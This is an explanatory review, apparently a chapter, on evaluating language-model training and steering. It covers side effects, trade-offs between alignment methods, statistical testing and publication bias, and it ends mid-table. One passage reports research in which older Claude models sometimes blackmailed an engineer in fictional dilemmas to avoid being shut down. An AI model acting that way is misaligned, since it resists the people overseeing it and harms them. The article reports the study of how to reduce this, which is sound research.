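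One explanation for the losses is that training works on problems the model can already solve some of the time. A typical setup lets the model try each problem eight times. If it succeeds once, its chance of success on each try is probably near 1/8, which makes pass@256 equal to 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or practically 1. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can't raise pass@256, and it narrows the range of solutions the model tries. Over 20 passes through the training data, the share of problems the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

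Chen and colleagues then changed the training to focus on problems the model rarely or never solved, a method they call BBG:

| Benchmark | Untrained, 1 try | BBG, 1 try | Untrained, 256 tries | BBG, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 63.3 |

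BBG improved on the untrained model with no detected loss at any number of tries tested, from 1 to 256. However, it scored lower on one try than GRPO, which reached 77.5% on MATH-500 and 39.6% on OlympiadBench, so choosing between BBG and GRPO still involves a trade-off. The experiments used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

Two other papers look at problems near the edge of a model's ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training makes a model stop solving problems for which it rarely produces correct solutions, because it can commit to a wrong approach before it happens to produce a right one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when every attempt at a problem fails, standard training has no successful solution to reinforce.

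Training on solvable problems might nevertheless extend what a model can solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that the chance of completing a long solution shrinks with every step. If a problem has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If the rate per step rises to 90%, it succeeds about once in eight. The model needs no new kind of step for this, yet its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries rises from less than 1% to nearly 100%. Whether to call this a new ability or an improved old one is partly a matter of definition, but a user would notice the improvement.

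*Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, found both effects at different times. Pass@1024 rose early in training, then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. The later evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the original finding: reinforcement learning can add some ability, but with standard methods much of the training often goes to problems the model can already solve, and on many benchmarks more problems become unsolvable for the model than become solvable.

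### Comparing alignment methods on five qualities

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measured several qualities that a single preference score would combine. They began with LLaMA-7B, an older open model, fine-tuned it to follow instructions, and then trained it further on preferences about helpfulness and safety, using four methods:

- **PPO** trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then uses its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning.
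- **DPO** learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
- **KTO** needs only a label of good or bad for each answer.
- **ORPO** adds a preference term to ordinary imitation of example answers.

A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer. Proactivity meant offering a constructive alternative when refusing a harmful request. Three automatic measures of diversity compared 16 answers to the same prompt. Human annotators checked 1,920 judgments and agreed with the judge on 98.4% of those about safety and 84.8% of those about proactivity.

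These are the scores on prompts like those in training, at a temperature of 1:

| Quality | Starting model | PPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.0 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 79.7 | 77.6 |
| Safety | 86.0 | 95.9 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 93.4 |
| Conciseness | 61.2 | 62.1 | 43.1 | 40.1 | 61.9 |
| Proactivity | 53.9 | 67.2 | 94.0 | 86.3 | 72.8 |
| Diversity | 46.9 | 48.0 | 47.4 | 45.9 | 48.5 |

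DPO raised scores on four qualities but lowered conciseness by 18 points. The added length helps when the model refuses a harmful request and suggests something better, but it makes ordinary answers wordy. If the evaluators had not measured conciseness, the results would have shown gains on every metric.

PPO and ORPO did improve on the starting model on every metric, but their gains in conciseness were under one point, less than the standard error of about 1.5 points for a benchmark of this size. Neither method kept its gains on every metric when conditions changed. At a temperature of 0.1, both lost conciseness on the same kind of prompts. On a different set of instructions, PPO's factuality was 1.6 points below the starting model's, which could be chance, and ORPO's conciseness was 4.6 points below, which probably isn't.

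Janiak and colleagues conclude that none of the four methods dominates the others. That conclusion is about choosing between the methods, so it doesn't imply that each one made the starting model worse at something. Two of them had no detected loss on the training-like prompts.

### The Value Alignment Tax

Training that changes one of a model's values may also change others. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, built a test for this from a psychological theory that divides ten broad values, such as security, power and tradition, into 56 narrower ones. They used prompts to generate 264 everyday scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics. For every scene and narrow value, a language model described one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, for a total of 29,568 items (264 × 56 × 2).

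The models rated the actions on a five-point scale before and after an intervention. Chen and Shen converted the ratings to scores from −1 to 1 and calculated the change in each value. The gain is the average change in the target value. To measure the tax, they correlated the changes in each pair of values across the items and combined the sizes of all the correlations into one number, nVAT. A high nVAT means values tend to move together.

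The word "tax" is misleading here because nVAT rises if an intervention to strengthen security also makes a model more honest in the same situations, just as it would if honesty fell. Chen and Shen say they count good and bad changes alike because both make an intervention less precise. That is a reasonable concern for a developer who wants to change only one thing, but a rise in nVAT does not by itself show harm.

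They tried prompts with two, four or eight examples on four models. The gains varied widely, from −0.18 (the model moved the wrong way) to 0.83. The tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02:

| Model and target value, eight examples | Gain | nVAT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, hedonism | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Qwen, stimulation | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek, security | 0.05 | 0.11 |
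| GPT, stimulation | −0.14 | 0.12 |

Chen and Shen emphasise that similar gains can come with different taxes, but the more striking result in these numbers is that very different gains came with nearly the same tax. If every gain required a tax of this kind, the intervention with a gain of 0.83 should have had a far higher tax than the one with 0.05. Some correlation will also appear by chance, so the scores would be easier to interpret next to the nVAT of two runs of an unchanged model.

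They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model to place less value on power and measured it at several points in training. With DPO, the gain rose from 0.103 to 0.125 between two of these points, while nVAT, for which lower is better, fell from 0.141 to 0.131. Later the gain fell to 0.109 and nVAT rose to 0.158, so stopping earlier would have been better on both measures. They write that supervised fine-tuning produced the higher gains, but its best gain in the listed results was 0.029, well below DPO's.

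### Whether every improvement must cost something

Nearly every improvement has some downside, if only because training uses computing time and almost any update will break a few answers. But if every question counts as something that matters, hardly any new language model is a Pareto improvement on an old one, and knowing that an update has a downside no longer helps to tell a good update from a bad one.

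A gain in one quality users care about does not always bring a noticeable loss in another. It would if the original system were already on the Pareto frontier, but developers rarely have a reason to believe that. Reinforce++ and BBG both raised single-try accuracy without a detected loss at 256 tries. Yue and colleagues also tested a model distilled from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and it stayed well above the untrained model across the whole range of tries. Distillation adds knowledge from a stronger model, so there is no reason to expect the student to lose its own abilities in exchange.

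These results do not rule out losses elsewhere. The tests of Reinforce++, BBG and distillation measured only correct answers to mathematics problems, and a distilled model might well write longer answers or become worse at conversation. The tests could also have missed small losses. Reinforce++ led the untrained model by 0.6 points at 256 tries on the 821 held-out problems, but the standard error was about 1.6 points, so the result is compatible with a true loss of 2 points.

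Someone who believes that every improvement makes something else worse can always suggest another aspect that nobody measured. Their objection is testable only if they name the aspect and say how large a loss they expect. For example, they could predict that longer answers will make this assistant at least a second slower, which an evaluator can check by timing its responses.

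## Testing for side effects

A side effect is a change in a behaviour that the intervention was not meant to alter, and it can be good or bad. Nobody can list every possible bad side effect in advance, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed, but evaluators can look for unexpected ones by measuring many behaviours, including some they don't expect to change.

Activation steering is a convenient case for studying side effects. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. To steer a model towards concise answers, researchers run it on prompts that call for conciseness and on prompts that call for the opposite, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering direction. While the model writes, they add a multiple of it:

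new activations = old activations + strength × direction.

Steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so switching it off gives an exact baseline. Researchers can also vary the steering strength and see how each behaviour changes, which is much harder with training.

### Building a matrix of cross-effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour changes others. They used 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and refusal strictness, and three open models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The procedure was:

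1. Build a steering direction for each behaviour and check that it changes that behaviour as intended. This worked for 52 behaviours on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen. The rest could still show side effects, so they stayed in the list of things to measure.
2. For each direction, find the widest range of strengths at which the model still writes normal text.
3. Choose five evenly spaced strengths in that range. At each one, generate four answers to each of 96 prompts, which cover six contexts such as coding and emotional support.
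4. Have an LLM judge score every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt and behaviour, fit a straight line relating the score to the strength. Average the slopes over the prompts and multiply by the width of the range.

The result is one entry in the cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. If the score for expertise falls steadily from 3.0 to 2.6 as steering towards conciseness increases from its weakest to its strongest setting, the entry is −0.4. Each model's matrix required about 128,000 answers and more than 8 million scores.

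### Separating real effects from noise

Measuring more behaviours also produces more false alarms. If steering changed nothing and an evaluator tested 67 behaviours at the 5% level, about three would still appear to change (67 × 0.05 = 3.35). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97%. Ong and colleagues tested 3,432 entries for each Gemma model, so about 170 could have been significant by chance.

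They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit this problem. It sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one at or below 0.05 × *k*/*m*, where *k* is its position in the list, and accepts every result up to that point. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false positives. After this correction, the smaller Gemma model had 1,124 significant side effects, so perhaps 56 of them are false positives.

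A correction for chance can't detect a fault in the measurement itself, so they also made other checks:

- **Random directions.** In a small control experiment, pushing the activations in a random direction changed scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.
- **Split halves.** They rebuilt each matrix from two separate sets of prompts. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.73 to 0.86, depending on the model.
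- **A second judge.** A model from another family rescored some of the answers, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's.
- **Smallest detectable effect.** The design could typically detect changes of 0.10 to 0.12 points or more, so a missing side effect may only be a small one.

The evidence is weakest on whether the scores measure the behaviours they are named after. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and agreement met the preset standard for only four. Two LLM judges can also make the same mistakes, so the matrix is better evidence that steering changed the answers than that it changed a behaviour such as initiative, as people understand it.

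### What the matrices showed

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs had a significant side effect, which is roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. On the smaller Gemma model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed nine.

Many of these side effects came from a few common patterns. The formula for the effective number of metrics gives 4.6 to 4.9 dimensions for the cross-effect matrices, compared with 23 to 26 when the researchers shuffled the entries. The largest pattern, a shift between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the matrices. This doesn't seem to be just the judge's halo effect, because the largest pattern in the judge's scores for unsteered answers accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variance.

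The side effects were often asymmetric. On the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Evaluators therefore can't assume that B affects A in the same way that A affects B.

The rate of side effects also depends on which behaviours are on the list. A list with many related qualities, such as explanation depth and giving examples, will show more side effects than a list of unrelated ones. The 33% to 50% range applies to these 67 behaviours under steering and can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training has side effects.

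### How well side effects can be forecast

If evaluators could predict side effects, they would know which tests to run first. A common shortcut is to assume that similar steering directions have similar effects. But A is exactly as similar to B as B is to A, so similarity can't predict when two directions have opposite effects on each other. The best version of this shortcut explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

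Ong and colleagues developed another method that needs only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers from the unsteered model. For each behaviour, they trained a probe that estimates the judge's score from the activations in a later layer. They also fitted a linear map *W* that predicts those activations from the ones in the steered layer. If *v* is the steering direction for behaviour A and *r* is the probe for behaviour B, the forecast effect on B of steering with *v* is the dot product of *Wv* and *r*. A positive value means that B is expected to increase.

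When a steered behaviour was left out of the fitting, the forecast ranking of its side effects correlated with the measured ranking at 0.35 to 0.39 on average. Ranking by the raw similarity of directions gave 0.14 to 0.28. Noise in the matrix would limit even a perfect forecast to about 0.83 to 0.91, so the forecast left most of the predictable variation unexplained.

The method was better at predicting whether a behaviour would increase or decrease. For the tenth of effects that it forecast to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, while always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. But the similarity method got the sign right for 66% to 75% of its own largest forecasts, and in a matched comparison, chance could explain the difference between the two methods on every model. The new method's clearer advantages are its better ranking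 and its ability to cover behaviours that have no working steering direction.

The forecast was worse at finding the largest side effects. When it was used to select five behaviours to check, 25% to 34% of them were among the most affected tenth. Selecting the behaviours that had changed most under other steering directions achieved 42% to 54%, but that requires many earlier measurements. A forecast can help an evaluator decide what to test first, but it is too inaccurate to replace the tests.

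### The ratio of intended to unintended effects

A matrix with thousands of entries is hard to use when choosing a method. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, summarised the trade-off with two numbers, using 18 datasets on refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning and related topics. If *y* is a score between 0 and 1 before steering and *y*′ is the score afterwards, then

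effectiveness = average of (*y*′ − *y*)/(1 − *y*) over the target datasets,

entanglement = √(average of (*y*′ − *y*)² over all the other datasets).

Suppose steering raises the target score from 60% to 70%. This closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so the effectiveness is 0.25. Four other scores change by −10, +6, 0 and −2 points. The entanglement is √((100 + 36 + 0 + 4)/4), or 5.9 points, and the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement is 0.25/0.059, or 4.2.

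They compared five steering methods. CAA, PCA and LAT add a direction, while DIM and ACE remove one. These are the ratios for reducing hallucination and bias in two of the models:

| Method | Hallucination, Llama | Hallucination, Qwen | Bias, Llama | Bias, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.33 | 1.20 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
| CAA | 0.79 | 0.24 | 4.26 | −0.05 |
| DIM | 0.30 | 0.49 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| LAT | 0.20 | 0.92 | 1.42 | 8.37 |
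| PCA | 1.76 | 0.58 | 2.13 | 5.31 |

No method was best throughout. The ratios also need careful interpretation, because a method that changes very little can have a high one. LAT has the highest ratio in this table, but even successful attempts to reduce bias closed less than 20% of the gap. The formula also favours targets with high starting scores. A rise from 95% to 96% counts as 0.20 in the numerator, while a one-point fall elsewhere adds very little to the denominator. Because the changes are squared, improvements also count as side effects. PCA had the best hallucination ratio on Llama even though its improvements to some social behaviours counted against it.

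Methods with the same target can have different side effects. CAA and PCA both made Llama much less likely to make claims that nothing in its training or prompt supported. PCA also reduced another kind of hallucination, in which an answer contradicts the text the user supplied, but CAA made it worse. Reducing the first kind therefore didn't have to worsen the second. We can learn little about one method's side effects by testing another, even if both produce the same improvement on the target.

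### Keeping the gain and reducing the spillover

Steering normally affects every prompt, including those where it isn't needed. Conditional steering adds the steering direction only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the prompts it is meant for. Siu and colleagues compared conditional steering with unrestricted steering and with their standard setup, which rejects any steering settings that change answers to ordinary prompts too much.

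For refusal, conditional steering was as effective as unrestricted steering and caused about as little entanglement as the standard setup. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective of the three and added only minor entanglement. It did worse for bias because the test prompts looked so much like ordinary ones that the check activated the steering too often.

Siu and colleagues call the refusal result a Pareto improvement, but the claim covers only two summary numbers. In one of the hallucination experiments, conditional steering still left Llama much more biased and worse at moral judgments.

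Researchers can also change the steering direction. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, studied how steering towards apparently unrelated behaviours can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. They searched for a single component of the steering direction whose removal would restore refusals while keeping the intended behaviour close to its original strength and without making the model refuse more harmless requests.

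Removing that component returned average safety to the unsteered level or better on two models, and to within one percentage point of it on the third. On average, the corrected directions kept between 88% and 113% of the intended effect, so most of the loss in safety could be removed without losing much of the benefit. False refusals on borderline prompts rose by about four points in the worst case.

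The constraints were necessary to keep false refusals low. In one experiment, removing the limit on false refusals slightly improved safety scores but raised false refusals by 13 points. Removing both constraints raised false refusals by 50 points. An evaluator who measured only safety would have preferred the version without constraints, which refused half of the harmless requests.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and found that side effects generally grew with the intended effect. On both models they tested, no activation steering method beat a well-written prompt on the target without causing more side effects overall. This is compatible with Li and Kasneci's result because the comparison didn't include their correction. Increasing a method's strength usually increases its side effects, but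 some of those side effects may come from a flaw that researchers can remove.

### Comparing at matched strength and matched cost

A method can appear to have fewer side effects simply because it does less. Here are invented results for two steering methods:

| Method | Strength setting | Gain on target | Loss of accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 20 | 6 |

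B looks safer when both methods use the same setting, but it reduces accuracy more when both produce the same gain on the target. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared side effects at a single setting of 2, using a method that replaces part of the model before steering it. In some comparisons the replacement reduced side effects and also strengthened the intended effect, so weaker steering can't explain the improvement. In others the intended effect changed less favourably, and matching its size would have made the comparison fairer.

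*Steering Under Compression* (2026) measures the loss of accuracy at the strength where the intended effect reaches a preset fraction of its maximum, such as half. The maximum comes from each run's own curve, so runs are matched on the size of the effect relative to their own maximum. If one model responds half as much as another, half of its maximum is also a smaller effect.

A control can also cause as much disruption as the intervention being tested. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared learned directions with random ones that disturbed answers to unrelated prompts by the same amount. The learned directions changed the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the random ones had an effect near zero. The size of the disturbance alone therefore does not explain the gain.

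Compute use also needs to be tested. Many prompting methods have a model criticise its answer, rewrite it, or debate with copies of itself. These methods all use more tokens, which often raises accuracy by itself. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared such methods with the simpler approach of asking the question several times and keeping the most common answer, using the same amount of compute.

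Mirzaei generated 16 answers to each question, then repeatedly drew smaller samples from them to estimate the accuracy of this voting method at different token counts. A method that used 1,600 tokens per question could then be compared with voting that used the same number. In 36 such comparisons on two mathematics benchmarks, no method reliably beat voting, and in ten the method was reliably worse. Two of those ten results remained significant after correction for all 36 comparisons. The models had only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so larger ones might make better use of self-criticism.

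Comparing models at one shared token limit may not be enough. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that the top-ranked model changed with the token limit on all three benchmarks it used. On GPQA, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters came first at limits of 256 and 512 tokens, but one with 70 billion overtook it at 1,024. Plotting scores across several limits shows such reversals.

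### Why "no significant drop" is weak evidence

Papers often report that a method caused no significant drop on other benchmarks. This may mean that nothing got worse, or that the test was too small to detect a drop.

Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 questions. The standard error is 1.8 points for one score and 2.5 points for the difference between two independently measured scores. Two such scores can easily differ by up to about 5 points by chance, and a true loss of 3 points would be statistically significant only about 22% of the time.

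Using the same questions for both versions reduces the standard error, as Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. If 10% of the answers switch between right and wrong, the standard error falls to √(0.1/500), or 1.4 points. The test then detects a 3-point loss only a little more than half the time, so failing to detect a loss is still weak evidence that nothing got worse.

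Mirzaei's results have the same limitation. The standard errors were mostly between 1.3 and 3.2 points, so some methods could be a few points better than voting without the experiment detecting it.

A non-inferiority test asks whether the data rule out a loss that would matter. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable loss. The new system passes if the upper limit of the 95% interval for its loss is below the margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes is the same as a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. These invented results use a margin of 2 points:

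| Measured loss | 95% interval for the loss | Significant drop? | Passes non-inferiority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | −3.0 to 4.0 | No | No |
| 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | Yes | No |

The first two systems have the same measured drop, and it isn't statistically significant for either, but there is good evidence that the drop is tolerable for only one of them. The third system is definitely worse than the baseline, but by less than the evaluator cares about.

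The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick one that the system happens to meet. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing it on a practical requirement, such as a service agreement, instead of a convenient round number.

Small margins require many questions. We can adapt a formula from Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, which studies versions of models that developers have shrunk to save memory. If a share *d* of answers switches between right and wrong, the true loss is zero and the margin is *m*, an 80% chance of passing requires about

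*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d*/*m*²

questions. In 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the median *d* was 12%. With a 2-point margin, that means about 2,350 questions. With only 500, the evaluator could expect to confirm a margin of about 4.3 points.

Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a margin, set in advance, for how much worse the compressed model could score, and none came with the models' answers to individual questions on the tasks behind the claim. Many of the claims may well be true, but readers could not check them against a standard set beforehand.

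Showing that nothing got worse is harder still, because the new system must pass on every metric. With ten metrics, independent errors and an 80% chance of passing each test, a harmless change would pass all ten only 11% of the time. Evaluators therefore need wider margins or far more data than a single comparison requires.

### When only the test score improves

A large sample doesn't help if the model was trained on cases too similar to the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a problem in its older Claude models, which sometimes took unethical actions in fictional dilemmas to achieve a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

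The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. The rate of bad behaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training answers also explained the ethical reasons, and to about 1% with a larger set of such answers.

These gains didn't carry over to separate automated audits, which tested for bad behaviour in a broader range of situations. A table of only the three dilemma tests would have shown a large improvement and omitted that failure. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

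Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice produced better results. This dataset was 28 times smaller than the largest set of dilemmas and much less like the tests, yet it reduced bad behaviour on the tests by the same amount. It also produced the best overall result on an audit. Improvement on tests unlike the training data is better evidence of a general change, although the audit also covers a limited set of situations.

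Anthropic used several of these checks in a project in which Claude searched for ways to correct ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The company rejected any method that reduced the trained model's general capabilities. It then tested the best methods on benchmarks that Claude hadn't seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements persisted. But the capability check covered a limited set of abilities chosen in advance, and Anthropic acknowledges that the accepted methods may have damaged others.

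## Results missing from the published literature

A team can test carefully for side effects and then leave the losses out of its paper, or never write the paper. Publication bias arises when researchers and journals publish studies with unfavourable results less often, so the literature over-represents favourable results. In selective outcome reporting, researchers publish the study but leave out the measures that came out badly.

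### Missing studies and missing measures

Suppose eight teams each test a different useless method on accuracy, speed and memory use. By chance, each measure gets slightly better or slightly worse, and each team gets a different one of the eight possible combinations, from three gains to three losses. The full record contains 12 gains and 12 losses.

If journals accept only methods that improve every measure, they publish one study, which reports three gains. If every team instead publishes only the measures that improved, seven studies appear, with four gains on each measure and no losses. In both cases, the field seems to be improving on all three measures.

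Readers can sometimes notice selective outcome reporting, such as when a paper on a more accurate method never mentions speed. They usually can't tell when a whole study is missing, and often the researchers never submitted it to a journal. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites an analysis of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, which found that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results (those that showed no effect).

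### Machine learning for fluid equations

A widely cited count of such problems in machine learning comes from physics. Engineers predict the flow of air or water by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure change over space and time. Standard numerical methods take longer to compute more accurate answers. A neural network trained on solved examples might give a good enough answer sooner.

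McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed or compute use with that of a standard method. They found 82, of which 76 (93%) reported that machine learning outperformed the standard method, four reported that it did worse, and two reported similar or mixed results.

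They then checked the 76 winners against two rules. The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be an efficient one for that equation. The first rule matters because a standard solver on a rough, less accurate setting could appear many times faster than the same solver on a precise one. Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 seemed fair. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains.

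McGreivy and Hakim also reproduced results from ten of the papers, this time using stronger baselines, and in seven cases the standard method did better. One 24-fold speedup turned into a tenfold slowdown, and a thousandfold speedup shrank to sevenfold. They mostly picked highly cited papers on simple problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field.

Weak baselines turn losses into apparent wins, as in the language-model papers described in "Comparison errors that raise every score at once". To find out whether losses also went unreported, McGreivy and Hakim looked at physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which learn a solution from the equation itself. PINNs are known to be much slower than standard methods at this kind of problem, and McGreivy and Hakim argue that researchers who use them know this. In a random sample of 60 PINN papers on fluid equations, five abstracts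 (8%) compared the method's efficiency with that of standard solvers. Among the 76 papers claiming a win, 61 abstracts (80%) made this comparison.

That contrast is partly a product of how they built the two groups. Each of the 76 papers had to compare speed or the computation required somewhere to be included, but the PINN papers did not. Seven PINN papers made the comparison, and five of those (71%) put it in the abstract, which is not far from 80%. The stronger evidence is that the other 53 left the comparison out altogether. Some of their authors may never have timed their method because they expected it to lose, but either way readers don't see the unfavourable result.

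The evidence for missing studies is less direct. In a separate random sample of papers on machine learning for such equations, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones. A researcher whose network is slower than the standard solver often moves on to another idea, which is a reasonable use of time but skews the literature. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of reporting bias, not proof, and their counts can't show how many failed attempts went unpublished.

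### What has followed

Later work on these equations has paid more attention to the computing time that papers leave out. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, graded claims about three methods and found the weakest support for those that matter most for replacing standard solvers, such as speed and generalisation to new problems. In the main application of one well-known paper, a network answered each query 440 times faster than the standard solver, but the end-to-end speedup was about 1.5 times.

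The difference comes from the computation needed to produce training data and train the network, which papers often don't report. If each of 1,000 training examples requires one run of the standard solver, the network has to answer more than 1,000 queries before it saves any computation. In Huang and colleagues' own test on one equation, a network with an error below 1% needed more than 30,000 queries to reach that point.

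The re-evaluations did not always produce worse results than those published. One method's errors were 1.8 to 40 times larger than reported on every non-trivial problem, but the re-evaluators' version of another method had only 0.6 to 0.7 times the reported error.

Others have proposed changing how the field compares methods. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) proposes that benchmarks report accuracy relative to the computation used and include the solver the network is supposed to replace. Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, offer shared datasets with hidden test sets, which make it harder to tune a method to the test. A shared test would also reduce publication bias if its organisers published every entry, including the failures.

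*Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) warns about weak baselines and asks researchers to report failures as well as successes. But it bases the warning on McGreivy and Hakim's count, whose newest papers are from early 2023, so it doesn't show that weak baselines are still as common.

### Routing papers that leave out the cost

A much larger review, *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, November 2026), shows selective outcome reporting in research on AI systems themselves. It covered 2,289 studies of routing, which means deciding which parts of a system should handle each input. A router inside a language model may send each token to a few of many small networks. Other routers send easy questions to a cheap model or divide a job among several AI agents.

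Hard selection picks one or a few of the available parts. Soft selection blends the contributions of several, which can improve the answer but often means running more of the system. The review compared what papers on each approach claim relative to their own baselines:

| | Hard selection | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| Better quality, among papers that report quality | 68% | 86% |
| Lower compute, among papers that report compute | 53% | 43% |
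| Lower latency, among papers that report latency | 25% | 30% |
| Papers that omit compute | 19% | 47% |
| Papers that omit latency | 48% | 73% |
| Lower compute, among all papers | 43% | 22% |
| Lower latency, among all papers | 13% | 9% |

Nearly three-quarters of the soft-selection papers give no result for latency (waiting time). In the results that papers do report, soft selection looks better than hard selection on both quality and latency. But if we count a missing latency result as no gain, hard selection has the higher rate of demonstrated latency gains, 13% against 9%.

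The same recount lowers soft selection's rate of compute savings from 43% to 22%, because it divides by all soft-selection papers instead of only those that report compute. Of every 100 soft-selection papers, about 53 report compute, and 22 or 23 of those claim a saving.

Of the papers on soft selection, 22% demonstrated that their methods save compute, and another 47% didn't report whether their methods did. The share of soft-selection methods that save compute could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 69%. For hard selection, the range is 43% to 62%. Since the ranges overlap, these counts don't show which approach saves compute more often. The true figure for soft selection is probably in the lower part of its range, because researchers who had achieved a saving would usually want to mention it. But some may have been interested only in quality and never measured compute.

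Even with complete reporting, these percentages wouldn't be fairly comparable, because the authors chose their own baselines. Mai and colleagues point out that methods that skip part of a model are usually compared with the full model, which almost guarantees a saving. Soft-selection methods are often compared with models that already use only some of their parts.

Across both approaches, 21.8% of the papers report a direction of change for quality but not for compute or latency, while only 1.8% report one for compute or latency but not for quality. However, 47.5% of the papers describe at least one outcome that was mixed or worse than the baseline, so the field's reporting conventions alone don't explain why a routing paper would report no losses.

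Mai and colleagues looked for publication bias by comparing preprints, which researchers post without review, with papers that name a journal or conference. Better quality was claimed in 73.5% of the preprints and 78.8% of the papers with a named venue. The odds of claiming better quality (the share that claim it divided by the share that don't) were about 2.8 for preprints and 3.7 for papers with a named venue. After adjustment for year and type of routing, the odds were 1.33 times as high for papers with a named venue as for preprints, with a 95% interval from 1.08 to 1.63. For claims of lower compute and lower latency, the odds ratios were close to 1.

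We would expect this if reviewers favoured papers with quality gains and cared less about efficiency. It would also happen if better methods were more likely to pass review. Some of the preprints will probably be in journals later. The comparison also leaves out every study that nobody posted.

### Funnel plots and Egger's test

Statisticians can sometimes infer that studies are missing from the pattern of those that appeared. Suppose six studies measure the same gain, which is truly 2 points, and researchers publish only the statistically significant results:

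| Study | Standard error | Measured gain | Gain ÷ standard error (*z*) | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.4 | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | Yes |
| C | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.7 | Yes |
| D | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | No |
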